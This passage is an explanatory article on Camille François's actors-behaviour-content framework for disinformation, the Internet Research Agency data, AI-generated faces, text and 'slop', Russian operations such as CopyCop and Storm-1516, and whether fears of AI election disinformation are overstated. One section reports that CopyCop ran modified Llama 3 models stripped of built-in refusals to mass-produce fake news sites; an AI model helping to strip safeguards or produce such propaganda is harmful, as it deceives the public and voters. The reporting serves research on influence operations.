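# Camille François on generative AI, disinformation and trust and safety

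## Camille François's work and her ABC framework for disinformation

Camille François is a French researcher and technology executive who studies how organised groups use digital services to deceive, harass and manipulate people. She began this work as principal researcher at Jigsaw, a Google unit that "builds technology to address global security challenges", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Camille François*. She then became chief innovation officer of Graphika, a company that detects disinformation networks. Its clients included Facebook, Google and Pinterest, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *Camille François*. She therefore wrote her best-known work about platforms during years when she also worked for some of them.

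In November 2021 Niantic, the games company behind Pokémon GO, hired her as its first global director of trust and safety. Schaefer (2021) announced the appointment in *Welcoming Camille Francois to Niantic*, though later biographies list the post as senior director. She joined the faculty of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) in 2024–25, after some years there as a lecturer. Her rank varies between biographies, but Columbia SIPA's current page, *Camille François MIA '13*, lists her as assistant professor of professional practice. She is also founding president of ROOST, a non-profit launched in 2025 that builds open source safety tools.

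An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to sway a public. It may use disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive, but Pamment (2020) points out in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation* that a well-timed leak of genuine documents can serve an operation just as well. Misinformation is false material spread without intent to mislead.

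Trust and safety refers to the teams, rules and tools companies use to prevent and handle abuse of their services. In *Our Approach To Safety*, François (2023) counted product design as part of this work at Niantic, alongside rules and enforcement. Her team there dealt with child abuse material, violent extremism, harassment and cheating. Influence operations fall mostly under platform integrity, the part of trust and safety that protects a service from fake accounts, coordinated manipulation and election interference.

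### The Senate report on the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a "troll farm" in St Petersburg whose staff ran fake social media accounts in bulk. After the 2016 US presidential election, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence obtained data on those accounts from the platforms and commissioned two independent analyses. François co-led one of them with colleagues from Graphika and the University of Oxford. Their analysis, *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* (Howard, Ganesh and colleagues), appeared in December 2018, with François named last of five authors.

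The team worked for seven months under a non-disclosure agreement. Facebook supplied 67,502 ordinary ("organic") posts from 81 pages, 116,205 Instagram posts from 133 accounts, and 3,393 advertisements. Twitter supplied data from 3,841 accounts, and the team analysed nearly 8.5 million of their tweets. Google supplied 228 YouTube videos without metadata and 655 advertisements as images that were not machine-readable. The team therefore had to estimate how the IRA used YouTube from links in the IRA's tweets.

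Advertisements were the smaller part of the Russian effort, although American politicians had given them much attention. The 2,855 advertisements that Howard and colleagues could assign to a single audience cost about $74,000 in total. Organic posts reached much further. Facebook users shared them just under 31 million times and liked them almost 39 million times, and Instagram posts drew almost 185 million likes. Twenty of the 81 Facebook pages received 99.6% of the engagement.

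The IRA sorted Americans by race, identity and politics and gave each group its own pages. It aimed more advertisements at African Americans than at anyone else (841 in the Black politics and culture category alone), but before the election its most successful pages posted mostly to conservatives. Conservative pages urged their followers to support Donald Trump, while pages for Black audiences focused on police violence and then, as the election approached, on reasons not to vote. The team concluded that the activity of 2015 and 2016 was designed to benefit Trump's campaign. In the six months after the election, the IRA increased its output by 238% on Instagram, 59% on Facebook and 52% on Twitter.

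According to the report's executive summary, "over 30 million users" shared IRA posts, but the number is a count of shares, and Howard and colleagues later acknowledge that Facebook's data could not show how many separate people were behind them. The platforms also chose which data to provide. Facebook withheld the IRA's personal profiles and groups and supplied only activity in English. Most importantly, the data cover what the IRA posted and how users reacted online, so Howard and colleagues could not determine whether anyone voted differently or stayed home. They called for more research on the effect in particular states.

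### Actors, behaviours, content

Nine months later, François (2019) turned this experience into a framework in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a working paper for a transatlantic group of experts on content moderation and freedom of expression. She complained that each group concerned with disinformation focused on a different part of it. The American public debate was about actors (who is a Russian troll?), the technology industry had invested in policing behaviour, and governments were preoccupied with content. She said she did not want to impose a single definition. Actors, behaviour and content are "vectors", the routes by which a campaign deceives, and most campaigns use more than one.

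A stands for manipulative actors, who knowingly take part in disinformation campaigns, with clear intent, and hide their identities. Evidence of who they are includes where an account was registered, from which machine, and what else its operator has done. Platforms hold most of this evidence, and intelligence and police agencies hold some. For instance, US law enforcement tipped off Facebook about suspicious accounts just before the 2018 midterm elections. The methods for finding such actors come from cybersecurity, and platforms' rules had not kept up with them. When François wrote, no major platform's terms of service explicitly prohibited governments from running covert influence campaigns.

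B is for deceptive behaviour, the techniques that make a few people look like many. These can be automated, as with bot armies, or manual, as with paid engagement and staff who each run dozens of personas. Patterns across accounts can reveal them, such as the same messages posted at the same moment or accounts that mostly promote one another. Patient outsiders can sometimes find these patterns in public posts, but platforms have far more data. François noted that some platforms' rules prevented outside researchers from collecting the data they would need, or even forbade using data to look for deceptive behaviour.

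C stands for harmful content, which covers false medical advice, doctored video, and the hate speech or harassment that a campaign may amplify. The evidence is the post itself, which every user can see and judge. François thought this visibility was probably why regulators had concentrated on content.

She thought the emphasis on content was wrong partly because legislators struggle to define categories such as "hate speech" or "violent extremism", and human rights law protects much of what they would like to see removed. A policy built on content therefore puts free expression at risk. The group that published her paper agreed. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* quotes its founder, Susan Ness, asking governments not to bring about the removal of "undesirable, but legal, content". François's practical objection was that deleting a post does not stop the operator from writing another.

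Six days after the date on the paper, François took the argument to Congress in written testimony with Ben Nimmo, Graphika's director of investigations, and applied it to public attention as well as regulation. In their *Briefing for the United States House of Representatives*, Francois and Nimmo (2019) wrote that deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and other content got most of the notice, but that the impact of such material depends on how it spreads and who is hiding behind it. This is in slight tension with the paper's remark that the American debate was mostly about actors. The two claims can both be true, since people can be preoccupied with Russians and deepfakes at the same time. But the claim that "the debate" focused on content is better supported for governments than for the public, and François offered no measurement for either.

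Each letter also calls for its own remedy. Threat intelligence, the tracking of known adversaries, suits actors. Consumer protection law may suit deceptive behaviour, and content moderation suits content. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, François repeated the consumer protection suggestion aloud at the hearing and said people often leave it out of the conversation. A takedown in the Philippines shows why a platform's choice among these remedies matters. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts there, saying their operators had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. Because it acted on behaviour, Facebook did not have to rule on the hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs that the pages also carried.

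### The Internet Research Agency, letter by letter

François illustrated the framework with an IRA hoax from before the election. On 11 September 2014, a number of Twitter accounts with no visible connection reported a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St Mary Parish, Louisiana. Videos of the "incident" were posted, and officials and journalists received messages telling them to take shelter. Officials soon recognised the content as false. The behaviour became clear later, when it emerged that the accounts had worked together to imitate a spreading local panic. The journalist Adrian Chen described the campaign in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2015, but the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm the actor, the IRA, which had run the accounts. The three parts of the framework were thus identified in reverse order (C, B, A), and each required evidence that fewer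 people held.

The hoax is an easy case for the ABC framework because its content was plainly false. The larger campaign of 2015 to 2017 is a better test, and the Senate data make that test possible.

The evidence about actors was in account records. Howard and colleagues found Russian phone carriers and St Petersburg internet addresses in the metadata of supposedly American profiles. Platforms did not always look at the evidence they had. François and Nimmo told the House that a Twitter account posing as an unofficial voice of the Tennessee Republican Party was registered to a Russian mobile number, yet stayed up after three complaints from the real party. By April 2018 Facebook was removing IRA pages solely because the IRA controlled them.

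The behaviour is visible in how the accounts mentioned one another. Of the 3,841 Twitter accounts, 2,648 mentioned at least one other IRA account, and they fell into teams that matched their invented identities, with "conservatives" mentioning "conservatives" and so on. Anyone could in principle have collected those mentions, but only Twitter could have seen that accounts posing as liberals and as conservatives were working from the same internet addresses.

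Much of the IRA's content was ordinary. Its pages posted patriotic slogans, stories about soldiers, Christian encouragement, expressions of Black pride and kind words about Islam. Some posts were vicious, such as those describing immigrants as "parasites", and some used unsourced figures to claim that refugees lived better than veterans. But a moderator who judged the posts one at a time, without knowing who wrote them, would probably have left many of them up. This is the best support the IRA case gives to François's view of content. She and Nimmo cautioned, however, that platforms may have deleted the most hateful posts long before anyone was looking for Russians, in which case the surviving archive is milder than the campaign was.

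### What the three letters leave out

The ABC scheme caught on, and François used it in her own rules at Niantic, which covered abusive content such as violent threats, behaviour such as cheating, and unwelcome actors such as terrorist organisations. Its effect on practice elsewhere is harder to judge, because she was partly naming what the better investigators already did. Facebook's policy against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the usual example of an ABC-style rule, dates from 2018, before the paper was published.

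The main criticism came in April 2020 from Alexandre Alaphilippe, director of the EU DisinfoLab, a European research group. In *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework*, published by Brookings, he argued that the framework ignores the structure of the platforms. He proposed adding a D for distribution, covering recommendation algorithms, targeted advertising, and the design choices that determine how far a message travels. The EU DisinfoLab had found that Facebook's recommendation system promoted pages carrying disinformation from a French white supremacist group, which helped that group reach nearly half a million followers. Outsiders can hardly study distribution on encrypted services such as WhatsApp.

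François discusses algorithms in a paragraph under B, where she calls algorithmic reinforcement a core concern and regrets that researchers lack the data to examine it. The dispute is therefore partly about which category algorithms belong in. Alaphilippe still seems to have the stronger argument. A recommendation system that promotes a false story doesn't deceive anyone about its identity, and fixing it requires changing the product rather than getting better at catching trolls. An analyst who studies the IRA's 81 Facebook pages using only A, B and C has no category for how much Facebook's own systems helped the twenty pages that took nearly all the engagement.

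The framework's actor and behaviour categories are also hard to apply. François's manipulative actors know what they are doing, but Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, described how hard it is to tell an orchestrated operation from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd. The problem became pressing in the 2020 US election. According to the summary of an interview with François in the Center for Humane Technology's *Disinformation Then and Now* (2021), real people, some with verified accounts, drove the spread of falsehoods they believed. Such people may do as much damage as a troll farm, but they are not manipulative actors in François's sense, so the framework fits a covert foreign operation much better than a domestic rumour.

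James Pamment extended the framework to ABCDE in September 2020, in a Carnegie Endowment series commissioned by the EU's diplomatic service. His D stands for degree, meaning the scale of the spread and the audiences it reached, whereas Alaphilippe's D concerned the systems that produce the spread. E stands for effect, the harm a case threatens to elections, public health, safety or trust. Pamment intended the framework to help officials decide whether they faced a mistaken citizen or a hostile state, and which EU body should respond. Later writers tend to cite his version, as Koeppel (2024) does in *Online Content is a Commodity*.

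The E, for effect, is the most useful addition and also the least finished. Pamment would have analysts judge effect from indicators gathered under the other four letters, which gives an estimate of how serious a case looks but doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. François and Nimmo had the same problem a year earlier. They told the House that just over 40 million accounts had followed one or more of the assets Facebook had taken down, but warned that follower counts are a very imperfect proxy for impact. They still called the impact "very real" and offered the growing number of operations as ample evidence that the methods work. That inference is weak, because governments and marketing firms buy plenty of things that don't work. A rise in influence operations shows only that the people paying for them expect a return.

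## What generative AI changes in influence operations and on platforms

Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Influence operations first used it on a large scale to create images of faces. On 20 December 2019, Facebook removed a network of 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that spread pro-Trump messages and attacks on the Chinese government. Its operators had spent more than $9 million on advertising, according to the South China Morning Post. Facebook and outside researchers linked the network to the Epoch Media Group, an American publisher.

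Dozens of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. François's employer, Graphika, examined part of the network with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which described the network's use of fake faces as the first on a large scale that the researchers knew of. *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, 2019) reports the findings. François is not among its nine authors.

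Trolls could use generated faces to avoid Facebook's filters for copied photographs, which might expose an account that used a stranger's portrait. In François's ABC framework (manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour, harmful content), the faces hid who was behind the accounts and helped a few people pass for many, but did not affect the content. The faces also had flaws, such as misshapen ears and distorted backgrounds, which helped the researchers spot them.

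The technique spread quickly. OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) reported that more than two-thirds of the influence operations that Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed in a year used computer-generated profile pictures. Ben Nimmo, who had moved from Graphika to Meta, thought the operators saw the faces as an increasingly good way to hide. But the faces had not hidden these operators well enough to keep Meta from catching them, and the count leaves out any operations Meta missed.

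### Synthetic text

François turned to text at about the same time. In late 2019 she sent her team an email written by a text generator. It began with sensible worries about disinformation and democracy, then called disinformation the "grey goo of the internet" and proposed to solve the problem with a "holographic holographic hologram". The Financial Times' *Spreading fake news in politics and business* (2020) described the experiment and quoted her conclusion that synthetic text, or "readfakes", "could really power a new scale of disinformation operation".

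Her prediction was about the quantity of propaganda. She did not claim that machines would write it better than people, and the email would have been poor evidence for that. In the same article, she also described a growing trend unrelated to AI, the hiring of marketing firms to run deceptive campaigns. Using these firms makes it harder to find out who is paying.

*Beyond speculation* (2025) found a growing share of machine-written text in real-world disinformation datasets in several languages. But when François returned to the subject at length in 2026, much of the material that worried her came from people who weren't running influence campaigns.

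### AI slop

On 5 March 2026 Columbia and the Hewlett Foundation brought 20 people from social media companies, AI developers, universities, journalism and advocacy groups to a workshop in California on "AI slop". François hosted it with her Columbia colleagues Jen Weedon and Jeremie Ponak. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), published that June, contains the proceedings, with contributions from participants. Much of the text reports the participants' arguments or earlier research. François alone signed one passage, and the rest is joint work.

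The three describe slop as high-volume synthetic content that people make quickly and optimise for engagement rather than depth. They add that the term has no agreed definition. They worry that if it comes to cover spam, bad taste, political messaging and experimental art alike, it could become a partisan weapon, as "fake news" did after starting as a label for invented stories.

Workshop participants drew up the "Slop Funnel", their most concrete attempt to set a boundary around slop. It narrows from creative and productive uses of AI to low-quality slop, then to deliberately harmful material such as election misinformation, and finally to scams, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. At the slop stage, the harm is real but diffuse, and platforms' rules give moderators little basis for decisions.

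The boundary isn't very consistent. Weedon and colleagues call the third stage "arguably not slop at all", yet the diagram labels it "intentionally harmful AI slop". The diagram also includes sloppy AI-written office work as an example of slop, but elsewhere they exclude it from their main definition because no algorithm amplifies it. A platform that based a rule on this funnel would first have to decide whether each of these counts as slop.

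#### Why people make it

The economic account is stronger than the definition. AI has brought the cost of producing a video or article close to zero, while advertisers still pay for views. YouTube reportedly pays about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, so producers anywhere earn most by targeting Americans. In France, the journalist Jean-Marc Manach found more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French. Search-optimisation specialists ran them to earn advertising money by getting their stories into Google's personalised news feed.

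Such a business can turn political by accident, as it did for a 17-year-old in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. In late 2025 he was posting AI videos to see what would catch on, including ones of lions attacking pedestrians in Paris and a man turning into a snake. In December he tried fake breaking news, first about a coup in Benin and then about one in France. The French video drew over 12 million views on Facebook. Meta refused to take it down, and President Emmanuel Macron's public complaint brought the teenager more followers.

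The video earned him €7. At YouTube's American rates, an audience of that size would have earned him at least $60,000. But platforms exclude dozens of countries from their payment schemes, which is why slop tutorials recommend disguising one's location. He then advertised lessons in AI video at about €10 an hour. His case therefore fits multilevel marketing, one of the comparisons Weedon and colleagues make, better than the idea of easy advertising money.

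It also fits poorly into François's original framework. The boy knew the coup was false, but he had little interest in France or in politics, and knowing his name would not help anyone assess a foreign threat. At the workshop, Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online manipulation, argued that the actor hardly matters for content farms. If knowing who the actor is changes how serious a case looks, "slop" is probably the wrong word for it. She thought the important novelties were in behaviour, such as swarms of automated replies that imitate a consensus. Mediocre fake reviews that would be trivial on their own matter when there are 10,000 of them.

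#### What harm it does

Some harm is direct and traceable to a particular post. Spam networks used images such as "Shrimp Jesus", which was popular on Facebook in 2024, to collect followers whom they later sent to scam sites or pages full of advertisements. The rest of the harm builds up slowly, as people spend longer checking what they read and AI content crowds out human work. A long-running maker of history videos told the news site 404 Media that his views had fallen by about 60 percent in a year, and he blamed AI competitors. Outsiders would need YouTube's ranking data to test his explanation.

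DiResta added that slop also does political harm by giving cover to more targeted deception. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, that had been altered to make her look tearful and darken her skin. The post carried no label. In DiResta's view, a year of cartoonish AI posts had made it easier for officials to dismiss this one as a meme. This is a plausible reading of one incident, but politicians were dismissing things as jokes long before image generators existed.

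Generative AI also helps people whom a strict policy on AI-generated content would hurt. When the Turkish authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in 2025, his party generated a speech in his voice and played it to thousands of demonstrators. In Venezuela, media organisations used synthetic newsreaders to present the work of journalists who risked arrest. Sarah Shirazyan of Stanford University, who wrote that part of the proceedings, warned against suppressing such speech while trying to remove slop.

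Weedon and colleagues concede that the evidence for a general decline of the information environment is uneven. Platforms control the data, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook. EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found AI-made or AI-altered disinformation in 211 of 1,253 fact-checking articles in February 2026, or 17 percent. But such counts don't fill the gap, because fact-checkers look for claims and so miss AI images that make none, such as a picture of Jesus made of shrimp.

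#### The Ouroboros

In the passage she signed, François describes a feedback loop that she names after the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail. Developers train models on the web, including social media, so the models learn the style of whatever already does well there. Models trained on similar data produce similar output. Platforms promote this slop because it is easy to make and catches attention, even when it doesn't hold it. Ordinary people see that it gets views and start making it, or selling lessons in how to make it. The results fill the web, and developers collect them to train the next models.

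Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in a 2024 *Nature* paper that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output deteriorate and lose the rarer parts of the original data. François builds on this finding by considering the platforms and people involved. She stresses that the newcomers are "not propagandists or troll farms, but people looking for income", and says this decentralised form of production feels new.

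The link back to training is probably the weakest part of the loop. Shumailov's result depends on indiscriminate training, and developers can filter the data they collect. François accepts that the size of the effect is contested, and the joint text lists how it develops in real systems as largely unknown. Her claim about newcomers is easier to believe, although the Financial Times reported in 2020 that people had already taken up the trolls' methods for profit. Beginners now need less skill and money than they did then.

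She ends by asking whether the loop will bring about the collapse of social media as people have known it, and whether that "might not be such a bad thing". In August 2026 she told *The New York Times* that platforms that handle slop badly will lose users. The closest thing to a test so far is Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video. Its users peaked at around a million and then fell below 500,000, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Sora is a limited test, though, because it offered only AI video. Synthetic posts seem to do well when they are mixed with human ones, as they are on the big platforms, where friends and habit also keep users from leaving.

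#### What platforms could do

Weedon and colleagues say they are mapping options rather than recommending any, but they are more hopeful about some than others. They treat ranking and payment as among the most immediate points of leverage, and cite YouTube, which by mid-2025 had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that automated slop production. Makers of AI tools could limit bulk publishing or charge by use, which would hurt slop farms more than hobbyists, though nobody has measured how sensitive the farms are to price.

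They expect less from labels. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford found that telling readers a text was AI-generated changed who they thought had written it but not how much it persuaded them. Labels are also easy to remove, and many of the slop videos examined for the workshop had the creator's branding over the watermark. Political parties could instead agree to follow rules themselves. In March 2026 Quebec's National Assembly unanimously called on its parties to follow a code against deepfakes and targeted misinformation, but the code is voluntary.

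The warning that a content-based policy will focus on a post's appearance or origin, and miss what people use it for, is François's 2019 position applied to new material. The emphasis on ranking and payment is a substantial concession to Alexandre Alaphilippe, who had complained that her ABC framework left out distribution. Weedon and colleagues say that such measures differ from trust and safety work organised around actors, behaviour and content.

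### The forged France-Soir article

Slop producers mostly want money, but a forgery from February 2026 shows what the same technology does for an operation with a political sponsor. François's three questions help separate AI's role from everything else. This analysis applies her framework but is not hers.

On 4 February a website posing as the French online daily *France-Soir* published an article falsely tying the French president, Emmanuel Macron, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the article claimed that the US Department of Justice had released emails from May 2017. The story then appeared on X in a video made to look like a news report. The real newspaper disowned the site the same day, and the foreign ministry called the article false. The site went offline after the newspaper complained, but the video was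 still up when Reuters published *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says* (2026) two days later.

Investigators found the behaviour more familiar than the story. According to a French government source quoted in Dawn's *France ‘detects bid by Russia’ to link Macron with Epstein*, the first account to post the video was a frequent relay for Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation active since at least August 2023. The source said many other accounts already under observation picked it up. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, detected the operation on the day the article appeared, according to Fakti's *France identifies Russian disinformation operation against Macron*.

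The same source tied the website "with a high degree of confidence" to CopyCop, a network of fake news sites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia. Officials named a culprit within two days, whereas platforms and the US government took years to confirm who was responsible for the Louisiana chemical hoax of 2014. The attribution was faster mostly because Viginum had been watching these accounts and sites for a long time. However, the public has to take it largely on trust, since it comes from an unnamed official.

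Viginum showed its evidence for earlier operations. Its study of 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025, published by the SGDSN, the French government's secretariat for defence and national security, includes domain registrations and server addresses. Usually, a disposable account (in 45 of the 77 cases) or a paid one first posted a video by a supposed whistleblower. In at least half the operations, a foreign news outlet then ran the story, so that it seemed to come from a respectable source. Viginum believes these outlets were usually paid. Pro-Russian influencers and the CopyCop sites then spread the story further.

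#### What AI supplied

AI served mainly to fill the websites. CopyCop's operators take articles from real media, have a language model reword them, and publish the results under the names of invented or defunct local papers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 141 new sites posing as French media, all registered between February and June 2025. The security company also found signs that CopyCop was running two altered versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and modify Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The versions CopyCop probably used no longer had built-in refusals, and no American AI company could cut off the service.

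Operators use most of this text to make a site look like a working newspaper until they need the site for a planted story. Little of it is meant to persuade readers. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future examined, only six had carried CopyCop's own fabrications or turned up on social media. The other 29 were republishing reworded news. Recorded Future had earlier found, in June 2024, that the network's new AI-generated articles received little or no amplification and that people had probably written the targeted stories.

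Storm-1516 uses AI more directly. Since at least February 2024, its operators appear to have used it to generate voices and faces, including for a fake accusation of sexual assault against the American vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz that drew over five million views on X in less than a day. But Viginum estimated that more than half of the 77 operations used hired amateurs, who read a script or supplied a voice, often in a strong Eastern European accent.

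#### What it did not supply

Storm-1516 used money, not AI, to reach much of its audience. The owner of one American X account admitted to taking $100 to post a video that falsely showed Haitians voting illegally in 2024, and the website *The South African* acknowledged receiving about €620 through an intermediary for an article. A French official quoted in *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* said the method had moved from bots to paying co-operating accounts per click. Language models make it easy to write posts for bots, but Storm-1516, which had access to such models, preferred to pay people who already had followers. François described this trade in hired manipulation in 2020.

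CopyCop still had a sponsor, even for its use of AI. According to Recorded Future, Russian military intelligence, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the servers on which CopyCop runs its models. Viginum was more cautious about who directs the operation. Its SGDSN study confirmed Dougan's role and close links to people near the Russian government, but described the GRU's coordination of the whole operation only as a possibility.

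These findings describe the network in 2024 and 2025 and don't establish that a model wrote the forged *France-Soir* article, which a person could have written in an afternoon. But AI had made it possible for the operators to keep hundreds of plausible newspapers running and to lose any one of them with little harm to the operation.

The best measurement of that change comes from DC Weekly, one of Dougan's first fake news sites. *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators adopted generative AI. Output rose and the articles covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive than the earlier ones.

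This supports what François said in 2020 about scale. It is not evidence that AI made individual articles more convincing, but an operator still benefits from publishing more without losing persuasiveness. The size of the gain is less certain, because the operators chose when to adopt the tools and may have changed their budget or targets around the same time. A before-and-after comparison of a single site therefore can't show that AI caused the whole increase.

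## Whether fears of AI-driven disinformation are overstated

François gave her clearest public warning about AI and elections on 24 January 2024, while leading a discussion at Columbia about that year's votes. She said that AI was advancing just as major technology companies were "rolling back safety safeguards … and dismantling election security teams" (Campos, 2024, *Exploring the Threat of AI to Electoral Integrity*). She called Slovakia's recent election a cautionary tale because deepfakes had helped disrupt it. In the published account, she didn't predict that AI would change the result of any election.

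François does not appear to have said publicly since then whether fears of AI-driven disinformation are overstated. The closest statement is in the 2026 proceedings on AI slop, where Weedon and colleagues report research suggesting that people largely did not use generative AI for large-scale misinformation on platforms in the 2024 elections. That statement is jointly written and describes other people's findings. They also write that cuts to trust and safety teams have strained content moderation, which was the other half of François's warning.

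In April and October 2026, François sat on panels at Columbia with the journalist Maria Ressa and Hillary Clinton. Columbia Journalism School's (2026) account of the April discussion does not quote her. The October panel was about technology and authoritarianism, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *Recent Events*, which doesn't include any of her remarks either. François and Ressa also run a Columbia programme on technology and democracy together, but that doesn't mean François shares Ressa's views.

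### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, a fake audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. The recording came out during the legal pause in campaigning, when it was hardest to rebut. Šimečka's party won about 18 percent of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's more Russia-friendly Smer, which won about 23 percent.

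Some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik found that claim far too simple in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Slovak voters were already unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, many had little trust in institutions, and politicians spread false stories themselves. The recording may have changed some votes, but five points is a wide gap to attribute to a clip that circulated for two days. Its effect is also hard to measure, because there is no comparable group of Slovak voters who couldn't have heard it.

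François's reported wording is more defensible than the commentators', since a false accusation of fraud on the eve of a vote is disruptive whether or not it changes the result. The case is a less clear example of weakened defences, because Meta's rule on manipulated media at the time covered doctored video but not audio. Even a larger election team would have lacked a clear rule to apply.

### Ressa's alarm

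Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler in 2012 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. *We Face a ‘Tech Coup’ and an ‘Information Armageddon’* (Myska, 2026) recounts how she became the target of a state-sponsored campaign of arrests and online abuse when Rappler investigated President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Both phrases quoted in the title are Ressa's. "Tech coup" refers to what she sees as a growing alliance between authoritarians and the big technology companies.

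Maria Ressa links the design of social media to election results. She calls the public information ecosystem "toxic sludge" that is addictive, manipulative and optimised for profit, according to YPO's *Information Armageddon and the Battle for Facts* (2026). She says that when technology outpaces government safeguards, distorted realities help illiberal leaders win elections. A month before the 2024 US election, she warned that Americans would vote with fewer facts, less shared reality and more fear, anger and hate (Noel, *Journalist and Nobel Peace Laureate Maria Ressa Addresses the Corruption*, 2024).

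She also doubts that AI can repair the damage. In 2023 remarks quoted in GZERO Media's *AI, election integrity, and authoritarianism*, she said that AI as a defence "will always be behind the eight-ball because it is reactive". A detection system needs terabytes of data before it can identify the patterns of a malicious campaign, and the lies have already spread by then.

Fake videos are a small part of Ressa's complaint, which is mostly about who controls the channels. Emily Bell, a Columbia journalism professor, made a similar complaint at the April panel, objecting that a handful of companies can "shut off or elevate whatever they want" without accountability. A year of elections without a decisive deepfake therefore doesn't refute Ressa, although it is hard to say what would. Her claim that distorted realities decide elections is the easiest part of her argument to test, and the part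 sceptics have the most evidence against.

### The sceptics' case, tested

Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest sceptical argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the predicted effects of generative AI on the 2024 elections did not happen, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. They limit the argument to broadly democratic countries, so it has little bearing on a government that uses trolls and courts against a journalist. They also share some of Ressa's worries, and list attacks on journalists and the intimidation of election officials among the threats they consider more pressing than AI.

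The dispute is easier to judge if one asks separately whether AI increases the volume of disinformation, its reach, its persuasiveness, and people's general distrust.

#### Volume

AI has almost certainly increased the volume of disinformation. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, produces fake news reports, often under the logos of real media. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 pieces of its content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the roughly eight months to May 2025, most of them made with AI tools. The monthly rate more than tripled between the two periods. Some of the rise may come from the researchers getting better at finding the material, but it fits the jump in output that Morgan Wack and colleagues measured at DC Weekly.

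Simon and Altay accept for the sake of argument that AI will increase the supply of misinformation, and even assume that people will use it for nothing else. They argue that supply was never what limited how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds plenty of false material that nobody reads, and anyone can make more by taking a photograph out of context. People who consume a lot of it usually go looking for it. A 2024 review by Ceren Budak and colleagues, which Simon and Altay cite, found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low overall and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. More supply would matter mainly where little other information exists, for instance when people search for a subject that no reliable source has covered.

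This argument is persuasive about ordinary readers, but Operation Overload also targets journalists and fact-checkers. Its operators send them fakes and ask them to investigate, which wastes the checkers' time and may get the story into the news. Low demand for disinformation doesn't protect checkers as it does ordinary readers, since checkers can't ignore a claim just because it doesn't appeal to them.

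#### Reach

Most AI-made propaganda seems to reach very few people. In the summer of 2026, pro-Russian operators targeted three French politicians, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal, with fakes ahead of the 2027 presidential election. The media covered the fakes widely, but very few internet users saw them directly, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026). Many more people presumably learned of them from the reporting. That may be harmless when a journalist begins by calling the story false, but it gives the operators publicity they had failed to get themselves.

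*Cheap Tricks*, from François's former company Graphika, found the same pattern more broadly. It judged expectations of sophisticated AI-enabled operations "largely overstated" compared with what investigators had documented. The content often had poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried the image generator's watermark. Engagement figures showed that it reached few real users. François had left Graphika by then, so the paper is not evidence of her views.

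Simon and Altay attribute the low reach to how people choose what to trust. Most people follow a few familiar sources for political news, and the source matters more to them than how polished the content looks. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a flawless one from an unknown account, because viewers rely on the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the quality of a video but can hardly make the account that posts it more trustworthy. Storm-1516's practice of paying established influencers fits this explanation.

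Even when average reach is low, an occasional piece of disinformation can spread widely. The Burkinabè teenager's invented French coup and Storm-1516's fake accusation against Tim Walz both drew millions of views, though neither came from a source that people had reason to trust. Average reach is a poor guide because AI makes it so easy to try again that an operator can fail hundreds of times and still succeed if one attempt eventually spreads.

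#### Persuasion

Being seen is not the same as changing a mind, and political advertising offers a good test of how hard that is. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on online campaign ads with Google and Meta during the 2024 US presidential election. The experiments Simon and Altay cite suggest that such money buys very little:

- Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.
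- Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout.
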